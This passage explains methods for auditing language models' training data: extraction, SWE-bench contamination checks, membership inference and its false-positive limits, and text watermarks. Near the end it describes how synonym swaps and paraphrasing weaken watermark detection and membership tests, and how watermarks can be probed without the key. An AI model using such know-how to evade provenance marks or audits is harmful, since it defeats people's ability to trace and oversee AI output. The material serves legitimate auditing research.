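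First they had to remove quotations from the control books. Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which is certainly in the model's training data.

The thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 10^−27 to 10^−21. Even the highest corresponds to an average probability of about 0.38 per token, which is about the best the model ever did at predicting new prose by these authors. Stretches above the threshold made up 31.3% of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The share was 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code*. When the team raised each threshold 100,000-fold, the three shares fell only to 28.4%, 46.4% and 55.6%. These percentages don't come with a false-positive rate, because the stretches overlap and are not independent samples.

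A passage at the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* has p = 10^−21. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, an auditor needs enough attempts to satisfy

1 − (1 − p)^n = 0.95

which means n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p). For small p this is close to 3/p, or 3 × 10^21 attempts. At 1,000 attempts per second, they would take about 95 billion years, almost seven times the age of the universe.

Cooper and colleagues reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that scores higher than its controls and that someone could realistically get the model to produce. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies. An auditor who can only sample outputs would find less than a fifth of what an auditor who can see token probabilities can detect.

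Someone who controls the decoding can extract somewhat more than plain sampling does. A search that follows many promising continuations at once recovered 10.4% of the book word for word, using about as much computation as 20 samples per passage. It found some text that would not have turned up in 100,000 samples. Companies generally don't give outsiders that much control.

### Can a model complete text it never saw?

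An extraction test may wrongly indicate that a passage was in a model's training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained language models from scratch and collected the passages for which the models, given 25 tokens, produced exactly the next 25. They then deleted those passages from the training data and trained new models on what was left. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages.

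The 40% figure depends heavily on what counts as deleting a passage. It comes from a filter that removed only exact 50-token matches. Stricter filters, which also removed text sharing shorter runs of tokens with the passage, reduced the share to about 1%. Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining completions to near-duplicates, short overlaps and simple patterns such as counting.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the first version of the experiment with a model from the OLMo family and found many memorized passages in software licences and other boilerplate. One began with a 2013 copyright notice. Deleting that exact passage from the training data would not remove copies of the licence with a different year, and a model can learn the wording from those.

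Cooper and colleagues reply that a model trained on a near-duplicate of a text has, for practical purposes, been trained on the text itself, so completing it is memorization and not a counterexample. They also argue that a result from a procedure without matched controls is not evidence about a test that has them. A passage that any good model can predict, such as a run of numbers, would be compared with controls that are just as predictable, so the test would not flag it.

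The reply is convincing on the main point, though it understates the effect of the stricter filters, which did remove many near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues agree that most completions come from text the model trained on in some form. The two groups mainly disagree about whether a near-duplicate counts as the same text. For an auditor, a successful extraction shows that the model trained on the passage or something very close to it, but not which document it came from.

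That matters little if the question is whether a demo repeats old work, since a near-duplicate is old work too. It matters more when a developer denies having trained on a text. Developers often check for overlap by searching for shared strings. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI used runs of 50 characters for GPT-4 and Meta used runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. Liu and colleagues also trained models to reproduce a chosen text from data that contained only shorter pieces of it. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its check had not found a text, even though the model could reproduce it.

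### OpenAI's audit of a coding test

Companies also use extraction to check whether a model has seen a test in advance. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks drawn from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, a model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. Because the projects are public, the human-written fixes may be in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

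OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required adding a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

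1. For each task, GPT-5 received the task's ID, its description, the human fix and the tests.
2. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of the task, and could change its approach after each answer.
3. After every turn, a judge model assessed how much new information specific to the task had appeared and rated the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong".
4. For each "strong" case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in its own prompts.
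5. People reviewed the "strong" examples that OpenAI went on to publish.

All three models reproduced the human fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. OpenAI published one example from each model, and some are more convincing than others.

Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of its task. It returned the file name, the old and new versions of the pattern that Django uses to check usernames, and the line numbers of the change. A programmer who had heard about the bug might guess the new pattern, but could hardly work out the bug and the line numbers from an ID.

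The prompt gave GPT-5.2 the ID of another Django task and part of its description, which said that a login method shouldn't query the database "when username is None". The model named the right file and method and wrote the new condition, `if username is None or password is None`, followed by an early return. OpenAI calls this the exact fix. The added lines are the same, but GPT-5.2 put them at the top of the method, while the real fix has them after the code that looks for the username in a second place. The prompt had also supplied the username half of the condition, so the password check is stronger evidence of memorization, although a careful programmer might have added it too.

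The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is the weakest evidence that a model knew a solution. GPT-5 told Claude which behaviour a fix to the astronomy package Astropy had removed and asked for the lines involved. Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word, but those were the lines the fix deleted. They were in Astropy's public code before the fix, and any model attempting the task would have had access to them. The quotation shows that Claude had memorized part of Astropy, but not that it had seen the fix.

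OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, instead. The same procedure found some contamination there too, but it was rarer and milder, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

### What matched controls would have added

OpenAI reports no matched controls. It could have built them from bug fixes that the same projects adopted after all three models' training data ended, written up as tasks in the same format. GPT-5 would have received the same materials and 15 turns, and the judges would have used the same scale.

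Controls using fixes the models could not have seen would have helped show how often GPT-5 leaks the answer. GPT-5 had the human fix and could adjust its questions 15 times, so it might have gradually steered the other model towards that fix. A second judge looked for this, but a judge model can miss a hint spread over several turns. "Strong" answers on the controls would point to either leaks or fixes the models could predict without having memorized them.

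They would also have caught the problem with the Astropy example. A fix from after the cutoff may delete lines that the model memorized years earlier. If the judges rated such a case "strong", OpenAI would have learned that its scale did not distinguish knowing the code from knowing the solution.

Suppose OpenAI had run 99 controls and four had come out "strong". Because the scale is coarse, all the "strong" cases would tie, and each "strong" task would have a p-value of 0.05. With 500 tasks, about 25 would reach that level by chance even if no model had seen any of them.

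SWE-bench Pro is a rough control. GPT-5 had the answers to those tasks too but couldn't get a complete fix out of any model, so answers leaked by GPT-5 probably don't fully explain the complete fixes on SWE-bench Verified. But the two benchmarks differ in other ways, and Pro has some contamination too.

Even without controls, the Gemini example shows that at least one model had seen at least one answer. OpenAI gives no count of the "strong" cases, so its evidence is much weaker on how many tasks were affected. Readers also can't work out how much of any model's score came from memory.

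### Running the test on a suspected source

An auditor with query access could test the 2009 lecture notes by choosing 20 passages and giving the model the first half of each ten times. The score might be the longest run of words in any of the 200 answers that matches the real continuation. The auditor would then score 99 sets of newer notes the same way and rank the 2009 notes among them. Each newer set's score is also the best of 200 attempts, so trying many passages doesn't give the 2009 notes an unfair advantage.

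The auditor should choose the prompts and the scoring method before seeing any results, and check that no prompt contains words from the ending the model is meant to produce. Ideally, the auditor should also test the model that made the demo, because a later model may have trained on articles about the demo, including discussions of its possible sources.

The OLMo 2 results illustrate how much one extraction attempt can change an auditor's estimate of the chance that a passage was in the training data. Suppose the estimate starts at 50% and the auditor makes one greedy attempt at a 50-token ending. The model reproduces the ending for 0.74% of training passages and at most 0.04% of others. A match raises the estimate to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.04) = 95%, while a failure lowers it only to 49.8%. With a 10-token ending, a match raises it to only 80%.

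These rates are for ordinary Wikipedia passages. Text that appears many times in the training data is easier to extract, so failing to extract a famous poem would be stronger evidence that the model didn't train on it. But failure is weak evidence even when the test covers a whole book. Llama 3.1 70B trained on Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, yet only one stretch of it scored above the threshold. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, and Ahmed and colleagues caution that it may have memorized more.

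Even a successful extraction doesn't show that the demo copied the text. Extraction is also a poor way to check for copied ideas, because it tests wording. A model may have learned a proof technique from a paper without being able to recite any of the paper's sentences.

The auditor also needs a specific text that the model may have copied. Nasr's team avoided this by searching for ChatGPT's outputs in a huge collection of web text, but that showed what the model had memorized in general, not where a particular output came from. For the unit distance proof, nobody has found an earlier version of the whole argument, so the auditor has no opening paragraph to use as a prompt. The auditor could test whether the model reproduces papers on the number theory used in the proof, but mathematicians already assume that the model had seen those.

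## Membership inference: testing whether an item was in the training data

Extraction misses any item that a model was trained on but can't reproduce. Membership inference looks for a fainter sign that the item was used. Training adjusts the weights to make each training text more probable, so a model tends to assign those texts slightly higher probability than similar texts it wasn't trained on. The test turns this difference into a score, and a high score is evidence that the item was in the training data.

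The method comes from privacy research, which is why researchers call these tests "attacks". In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) asked whether someone who could only query a model could tell if a particular record was in its training data. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, and being in such a dataset can reveal something about a patient. Researchers call an item in the training data a member and any other item a non-member.

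### Scores from loss and rare tokens

The simplest score is the model's loss on a text, and a low loss suggests that the text was in the training data. The loss is the average of −log(p) over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. The value of −log(p) is about 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and about 4.6 for a token with probability 0.01.

Plain sentences get a low loss whether or not they were in the training data, so researchers correct for how predictable a text is. The Zlib score divides the loss by the text's compressed size, because text that compresses well is easy to predict. Other scores compare the loss with a smaller model's loss on the same text, or with the loss on slightly altered versions of it.

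Min-K% Prob, which Weijia Shi and colleagues published in 2023, uses only the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability. A text the model wasn't trained on usually contains a few improbable words, such as an odd name or number, and training on the text makes them more probable. Suppose passage A has eight tokens with probability 0.9 and two with probability 0.01, while all ten tokens of passage B have probability 0.37. Both passages have an average loss of about 1.0. With K set to 20, the test uses only the two least probable tokens in each passage, which have probability 0.01 in A and 0.37 in B, so B looks much more like training data.

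### The likelihood ratio attack

The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, measures how training on one particular text changes a model's loss on it.

1. Train many reference models, which are models similar to the one under test, on random halves of a pool of texts. Each text is then in the training data of about half of them.
2. Record the loss on the suspected text under every reference model.
3. Fit one bell curve to the losses from models that trained on the text and another to the losses from models that did not.
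4. Measure the loss under the model being tested, and compare the heights of the two curves at that value:

ratio = p(loss | trained with the text) / p(loss | trained without the text)

Suppose reference models trained on the text have an average loss of 2.0 on it, and those trained without it average 2.3. Both sets of losses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. A loss of 2.1 is one standard deviation from the first average and two from the second, so the ratio is e^(−0.5) / e^(−2) ≈ 4.5. The observed loss is therefore about 4.5 times as likely if the model trained on the text. This comparison avoids mistaking a predictable sentence for training data, because its loss is low under both kinds of reference model.

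Most auditors can't afford to train even one large language model, and they don't know a closed model's architecture or data well enough to imitate it.

### Tests that need only generated text

Companies usually let outsiders see a closed model's answers but not the probabilities behind them. Multiple-choice tests need only the answers. DE-COP, published in 2024, checks whether a model can tell the exact wording of a text from paraphrases of it. For the 2009 lecture notes, an auditor could show the model one original paragraph and three paraphrases in random order and ask which is the original. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. A higher rate is evidence that the notes were in the training data only if it also beats the rate on newer notes, because a model may recognize a paraphrase by its style.

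*Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) introduces SimMIA, which estimates how well a model predicts a text one word at a time. The auditor gives the model the text's opening words, samples the next word several times, and scores each sample by how close it is in meaning to the true word. If the true word is "Paris", the sample "France" gets partial credit. The auditor then adds the true word to the opening and repeats the process, so the model's mistakes don't accumulate.

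The auditor repeats these steps with several texts the model can't have seen placed before the passage. Yi and Li found that this lowers members' scores more than non-members' scores, so their final score depends on the ratio between the two runs. At ten samples per word, the two runs on a 32-word passage take about 31 × 10 × 2 = 620 sampled words. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) uses similar samples to estimate each word's probability, then averages the logarithms to approximate the loss.

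| Test | What the auditor needs | Possible on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, Zlib, Min-K% Prob | Probabilities for the tokens of a chosen text | Usually not |
| LiRA | The same, plus many reference models | No |
| DE-COP and similar quizzes | Answers to questions | Yes |
| SimMIA | Many sampled next words | Yes |

### How researchers report accuracy

Most papers report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. If three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three non-members score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the member scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

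The AUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would wrongly flag half of all non-members. An auditor cares more about the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, because a false positive could lead to accusing an innocent developer. To measure it, researchers set the threshold so that, for example, only 1% of non-members score above it, then calculate the share of members that do. A test can have a fairly high AUC and still detect almost no members at that threshold.

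### The strongest test under favourable conditions

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, measured how well LiRA can work when computing power is not a constraint. They trained over 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on web text from pools of up to 100 million documents. They trained each model for one pass over its data, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a common setup for language models. They used 128 reference models for each attack because doubling that number hardly improved the results.

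| Parameters in the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size and did not rise steadily with size. It went above 0.7 only when the team changed the usual training recipe. A 44-million-parameter model trained on half the data twice gave an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one trained on all the data once. A 140-million-parameter model reached 0.797 after ten passes through its data.

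Many texts in the training data had close to a 50% chance of being identified, and the verdict on a text could flip if the team retrained the model with the documents in a different order. Texts used late in training were easier to detect, and longer texts often were too.

Of the 1,000 texts that scored highest for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were in the training data and 287 were not. None of the 713 could realistically be extracted, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Membership inference can therefore detect training texts that extraction cannot, though here more than a quarter of even the highest-scoring texts were false positives.

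Hayes and colleagues knew the architecture, the training recipe and the pool the data came from, which no outsider knows for a closed model. They argue that their results set an upper limit on how well weaker tests can do in the same conditions. It is less certain that this limit applies to today's largest models. Larger models were easier to attack when the team kept the amount of data fixed, but companies also train larger models on more data.

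### Why earlier scores were too high

Earlier papers had reported much better results, with AUCs of around 0.8 from tests that needed far less computation than LiRA. Many of those scores came from benchmarks whose members and non-members differed in date. WikiMIA, the benchmark that Weijia Shi's team published with Min-K% Prob, uses Wikipedia articles about events before 2017 as members and articles about events after the start of 2023 as non-members.

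A model may predict the newer articles less well because its training data contains nothing about the events, even if it never trained on the older articles either. Training on other pages about a 2014 hurricane, for example, would make a Wikipedia article on it easier to predict. The text alone can also reveal the answer, since anyone who sees "6 February 2023" in a passage can classify it correctly without consulting a model.

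In 2024 Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr compared published membership tests with "blind" baselines, which predict membership from the text alone and never query the model. A typical baseline is a bag-of-words classifier, which looks only at which words appear and how often. The baselines beat the tests on the benchmarks that the tests' developers had used. When Michael Duan and colleagues compared training texts with held-out texts from the same collection, the tests barely beat guessing. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) cites both results, along with work by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, as evidence that current tests are largely ineffective when training and non-training texts are alike.

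*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the error can be. The researchers gave a small model extra training on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. The loss test had an AUC above 0.95 when the non-members were titles from Trump's second term, but about 0.6 when they were Biden-era titles held back from training. Most of the test's apparent success came from differences in how the two administrations wrote titles.

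The published results on closed models have this flaw. In Yi and Li's benchmark, WikiMIA-25, the members are Wikipedia events from 2015 and 2016, and the non-members date from March to September 2025. On 120 members and 120 non-members, Niu and colleagues report that SimMIA had an AUC of 0.833 for GPT-5-Chat, 0.741 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.605 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Their own method identified an average of 42% of members across the three models, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

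The dates in the text can't explain all of this, since the scores differed between models even though the passages were the same. But the models may differ in how much they know about 2015 in general, and that shouldn't count as evidence of membership. Nobody seems to have published a text-only result for these closed models in which members and non-members come from the same period.

### Results with better controls

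Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built *OLMo-Detect* to remove such differences. They used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and matched members to non-members in nine kinds of data. For web pages, they chose members that had barely passed the developers' quality filter and non-members that had barely failed it. They also matched word use, and dates where they had them. Using infini-gram, they discarded non-members with 20% or more of their 13-token sequences in the training data. A bag-of-words classifier then identified members no better than chance.

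Of 15 tests that need no labelled examples, Zlib had the highest average AUC, 0.68, across models from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Min-K% Prob scored 0.66 and the plain loss 0.65. Two prompt-based tests scored 0.49, no better than chance: a multiple-choice quiz similar to DE-COP, and a test that names the dataset and asks the model to complete an item. Three tests that learn from labelled examples did no better than Zlib. An auditor with an open-weight model therefore gains little from a more complex method.

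Maths problems written for training and testing models were much easier to detect than other data. On GSM8K, a set of such problems in the form of school maths word problems, the eight most effective tests had an average AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.59 on data other than purpose-built maths. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo models, the five best tests averaged 0.97 or higher on GSM8K. Repetition doesn't seem to be the reason, because web pages that appeared more often in the data were harder to detect. Membership inference may be more useful for finding contamination than for finding one research paper among millions.

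Shi and colleagues also made a mismatched version of their benchmark by choosing members at random. On web pages about mathematics, this raised the plain loss's AUC by 0.29 and lowered Zlib's by 0.31. Poorly matched controls can therefore lead an auditor to miss a member or raise a false alarm, and the auditor can't tell in advance which will happen.

### Can anyone state a valid false-positive rate?

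Zhang and colleagues argue that no membership inference test, however good, can give convincing evidence that a production model was trained on an ordinary item, because nobody can work out how often the test would flag an item the model wasn't trained on.

Zhang and colleagues start by defining the false-positive rate for one item as the chance that the test would flag the item if the developer had trained the model without it. To measure that chance, an auditor would have to train the model many times on the same data minus the item. Outsiders can't do that, so they use substitutes. Zhang and colleagues reject three of them.

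Auditors most often use items from after the training cutoff as substitute controls. These differ from the flagged item in date, and the flagged item may also be unusual for this particular model. Suppose that half of all models not trained on an essay would still assign it high probability by chance, while every such model would assign low probability to 99 control essays. The test flags none of the controls, so the auditor reports a false-positive rate near zero. But the auditor would wrongly accuse half of the developers who never used the essay.

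Another substitute is to compare items from just before and just after the cutoff. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues did this with arXiv papers from the month before and the month after the cutoff for OpenLLaMA, an open-weight model, and simple classifiers couldn't tell the two groups apart. But the method works only for items published just before the cutoff. The developer may also have collected its papers months before the cutoff, in which case none of the suspected items were in the data.

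The last substitute is an unpublished version of the same work, such as an author's draft. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model not trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because its training data would include reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction. Publishing a work changes the rest of the web, so a draft doesn't show how probable the published text would be to a model that wasn't trained on it.

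The rank p-value depends on the same condition. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is valid if the published item was chosen at random from the group, with the rest kept as controls, and if publishing it did not affect the model's other training data. Ordinary articles, proofs and pictures don't meet this condition, but randomized marks planted in a work before publication can. Zhang and colleagues also accept the extraction of long passages as evidence.

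Two replies try to make the test work in the ordinary case. In *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) concede that the question is intractable for a single item, and aim instead for a list of suspected members in which only a set share is wrong. They give each item a rank p-value, sort the p-values, and accept the longest list whose last p-value is small enough for its position. With ten items and a tolerated error of 10%, the limit is 0.01 for the first item and rises by 0.01 with each position. If the smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.028 and 0.2, the list contains three items. Their method also estimates how many of the candidates are members and loosens the limits accordingly.

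The guarantee holds only if the controls resemble the unknown non-members. Liu and colleagues suggest using items from after the cutoff as controls, a substitute that Zhang and colleagues reject. Liu and colleagues' tests on WikiMIA don't show whether this works in a real audit, because every non-member in that benchmark is also recent. In a real audit, the non-members would be as old as the members. The method also finds few members when the auditor sets a strict error target. In one set of tests with a 10% target, it identified between about 2% and 6% of them.

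Even and colleagues correct for the mismatch instead. They train a classifier to estimate, from the text alone, how likely each item is to be a member, and give more weight to non-members that look like members. A non-member with an estimated probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and one with 0.2 gets 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. This brought the AUC on the press statements down from above 0.95 to about 0.6, in line with the held-back titles. The method fails if no non-member resembles the members, and it gives an average over many items. The team says it can't identify the effect of training on any one item.

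Neither reply gives an error rate for a single old item in a closed model, so Zhang and colleagues are right that a flag can't serve as proof. It can still be weak evidence for an auditor who only wants to adjust an estimate, if the controls are good. A blind baseline, which doesn't use the model, is an easy way to check them. If a bag-of-words classifier can separate lecture notes from around 2009 from the newer notes used as controls, the membership score may reflect the same differences.

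### Paraphrased training data

A developer can also weaken the test by rewording the data before training. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) imagine a dispute in which the accused company has paraphrased the disputed text and the judge can't see the training data. They fine-tuned (gave extra training to) a finished 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a small collection of texts that other language models had reworded, keeping the meaning but few of the original words. They then ran eight membership tests with the original texts.

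| What the model trained on | Average AUC across five datasets | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.66–0.69 | 4–6% |
| Paraphrased text | 0.56–0.60 | 2–3% |
| Paraphrase without names, numbers, dates or document structure | 0.52–0.55 | 1–2% |

A panel of AI judges rated knowledge of the material at 47.8 out of 100 for the model without extra training, 49.5 after training on the originals, and 52.8 after training on the paraphrases. The gains are small, but paraphrasing did not reduce them.

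These results come from a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. When the team adjusted all the weights, the tests still had AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 on paraphrased data. Fine-tuning data is also easier to detect than ordinary training data, because the team trained the model on the small collection for three passes. A text that appeared once among trillions of training tokens would leave less of a signal for paraphrasing to remove.

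The developer need not intend to hide anything, because models such as GPT-5.5 also train on earlier models' text, which may paraphrase the source.

### What a flagged item is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that an item was in the training data, and the test finds 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. That true-positive rate is about what Ertan and colleagues measured on unaltered text. After a flag, the chance is

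(prior × true-positive rate) / (prior × true-positive rate + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate)

which is (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 36%. Of 1,000 such items, 100 would be members and 900 would not. The test would flag five of the members and nine of the others, so nine of the 14 accusations would be wrong.

An item that the test doesn't flag still has a 9.6% chance of being in the training data, hardly less than before the test. If the auditor had started with an estimate of 50%, a flag would raise it to 83%. The result therefore depends heavily on what else the auditor knows, such as whether the item was on a site that the developer says it crawled.

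The calculation also assumes that the false-positive rate is 1%. If the controls are slightly too hard for the model to predict and the true rate is 3%, a flag raises the chance that the item was in the training data only from 10% to 16%. Testing more passages from the same document averages out random noise but doesn't fix this error, because a mismatch between the document and its controls affects every passage in the same direction.

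Even LiRA's most confident verdicts in the study by Hayes and colleagues were only slightly stronger evidence. The top-scoring texts included 713 members for every 287 non-members. Since half the texts in the pool were members, a top score multiplied the odds of membership by about 2.5, which would raise a 10% probability of membership to 22%.

### From membership to a demo

Even if the auditor were certain that a source was in the training data, that would not prove that the demo copied it, and neither would a successful extraction. A training set of trillions of tokens includes most of the published literature in any field the model works in. To show copying, the auditor has to compare the output with the source.

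A flag, like a successful extraction, may not identify the right source. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests frequently flag non-members that closely resemble a member. Their tests could identify a group of similar items that a model had memorized, but not which item in the group it had trained on. An auditor who tests the published version of a proof may therefore get a flag because the model trained on a preprint, a set of slides or another author's exposition.

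An item that was not in the training data can also share its content with one that was. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a paraphrased or lightly edited text may keep all the information that matters without matching the original string. A developer's truthful statement that a particular paper was not in the training data therefore rules out only that version. The model could have learned the same argument from a translation, a blog post or a student's thesis, and even a near-perfect test on the paper's own wording might find nothing.

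## Watermarks, content credentials and marks planted in data

People add watermarks, content credentials and planted marks on purpose, so it is easier to work out how often a test for them goes wrong than it is for membership inference, which looks for faint traces that training leaves by accident. AI companies mark their models' output so that others can check where a file came from. Authors and benchmark makers can mark their own work before any model trains on it, then test whether a model has picked up the mark.

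### The green-list watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* introduced the simplest text watermark in 2023. It acts while the model is choosing each token.

1. A secret key and the preceding text set the starting point of a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a fixed share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. The software adds a fixed amount δ to the model's score for every green token, and the model then samples as usual.

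With δ = 2, the odds of getting a green token rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. If green tokens had a combined probability of 25%, it rises to 71%. If a single red token had a probability of 99%, the green share rises only from 1% to 7%. Predictable text therefore carries a weaker mark, and *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that a detector needs more of it.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, g, among the T tokens of a text:

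z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.25, 200 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5 ≈ 6.1. A text of the same length with 90 green tokens has z = 40 / 6.1 ≈ 6.5, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

A common rule flags a text when z is above 4, with a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000 according to the 2023 paper. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the z-score is imprecise and gives more false positives than expected. In the 200-token example, z passes 4 at 75 green tokens, and the exact chance of 75 or more is about 6 in 100,000, twice the stated rate. The calculation also assumes that tokens are independent, so a detector should count a repeated phrase only once.

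### Text watermarks in current chatbots

Google has used another method, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini products since 2024. The EU's AI Act has required AI providers to mark generated text since 2 August 2026, and Anthropic chose a version of SynthID-Text for Claude (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification*).

SynthID-Text draws several candidate words from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them. In each round, the key and the preceding words determine whether each candidate gets a 0 or a 1. A 1 beats a 0, and ties are settled at random. Suppose the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a 50% chance each, and a single round compares two candidates. If "overcast" has a 1 and "grey" a 0, "overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its chance is 75%. After other preceding words, "grey" may have the 1 instead, and over many contexts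 each word still appears half the time.

The detector recomputes the 0s and 1s for the words in a text and averages them. Unmarked text averages 0.5, while marked text in the one-round example would average 0.625. More rounds strengthen the signal.

OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. Over the following weeks it switched the watermark on for ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, and it lets business customers elsewhere opt in, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). The French company Mistral described another watermark in *Keyrings and TextOrca* on 2 December. Each company has its own key, so an auditor needs the detector from the company whose model produced the text.

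### How often text detectors work

The two best-documented sets of results both fix the false-positive rate at 1%.

| Watermark and text | Found at 200 tokens | Found at 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, answers to open-ended questions | 39% | 56–59% |
| textGrain, passages on psychology | about 80% | about 95% |

The rows come from different models, texts and detectors, so they don't show which watermark is better. Nemecek and colleagues measured SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a basic detector. OpenAI ran its own tests of textGrain. Mistral reports detection rates of 91–95% for its watermark at a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%.

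Detectors do much worse on code. Nemecek and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.55 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, because the model had so little choice in what to write. OpenAI says detection is "substantially lower" where word choice is less flexible, as in mathematics.

Editing quickly weakens the watermark. In OpenAI's tests on 400-token texts, detection fell from 92% to 66% when 10% of the words were swapped for synonyms, and to 17% when 25% were, according to *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a report in a Chinese science newspaper (樊, 2026). This is probably because each swap affects several scores. If a token's score depends on the four tokens before it, changing one token spoils its own score and the next four. With 10% of tokens changed at random, only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the scores survive, and with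 25% changed, 24% do.

Longer text can make up for some of this. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* found that green-list marks were still detectable after people heavily paraphrased the text, though detection took 800 tokens on average at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

Outsiders can't check most of this on the products themselves. OpenAI gives its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organizations. Anthropic's is in a private preview for groups including regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The Next Web (2026) noted in August that Anthropic had published no false-positive or false-negative rates.

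### Testing for a watermark without the key

An auditor without a detector can still try to find out whether a model watermarks its text. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried this on Claude Fable 5.1, whose text Anthropic says is watermarked.

Desyatirikov ran ten versions of a published watermark test and found no sign of a watermark. The test prompts the model to repeat a sentence that ends in a number, then add a word chosen at random from a list of four. A watermark biases word choice based only on the last few tokens, so a watermarked model should pick the same word more often after a particular number, however the sentence begins.

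Experiments on an open-weight model suggested why. SynthID-Text skips the watermark when the same preceding tokens have already occurred. If the software includes the prompt in this check, copying a sentence from the prompt turns the watermark off where the test measures it.

Desyatirikov then gave the model a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked for it without spaces, so that the model had to produce a token sequence that was not in the prompt. Fable's word choice now depended strongly on the number. The share of its most frequent word varied by 0.57 between numbers, compared with 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which Anthropic listed as watermarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some numbers than for others, and the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. On a similar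 test, the share later varied by 0.59 for Qwen3-8B, which has no watermark.

The best evidence came in November, after Anthropic added Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 to its list of watermarked models. On the same prompts as before, Sonnet 5's variation rose from 0.12 to 0.47 and its pattern resembled Fable's, which is hard to explain without a watermark. Haiku 4.5 barely changed, though it was also on the list. So a test without the key can miss a real watermark, and a positive result means little unless the same model was also tested before it was marked.

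### SynthID in pictures, sound and video

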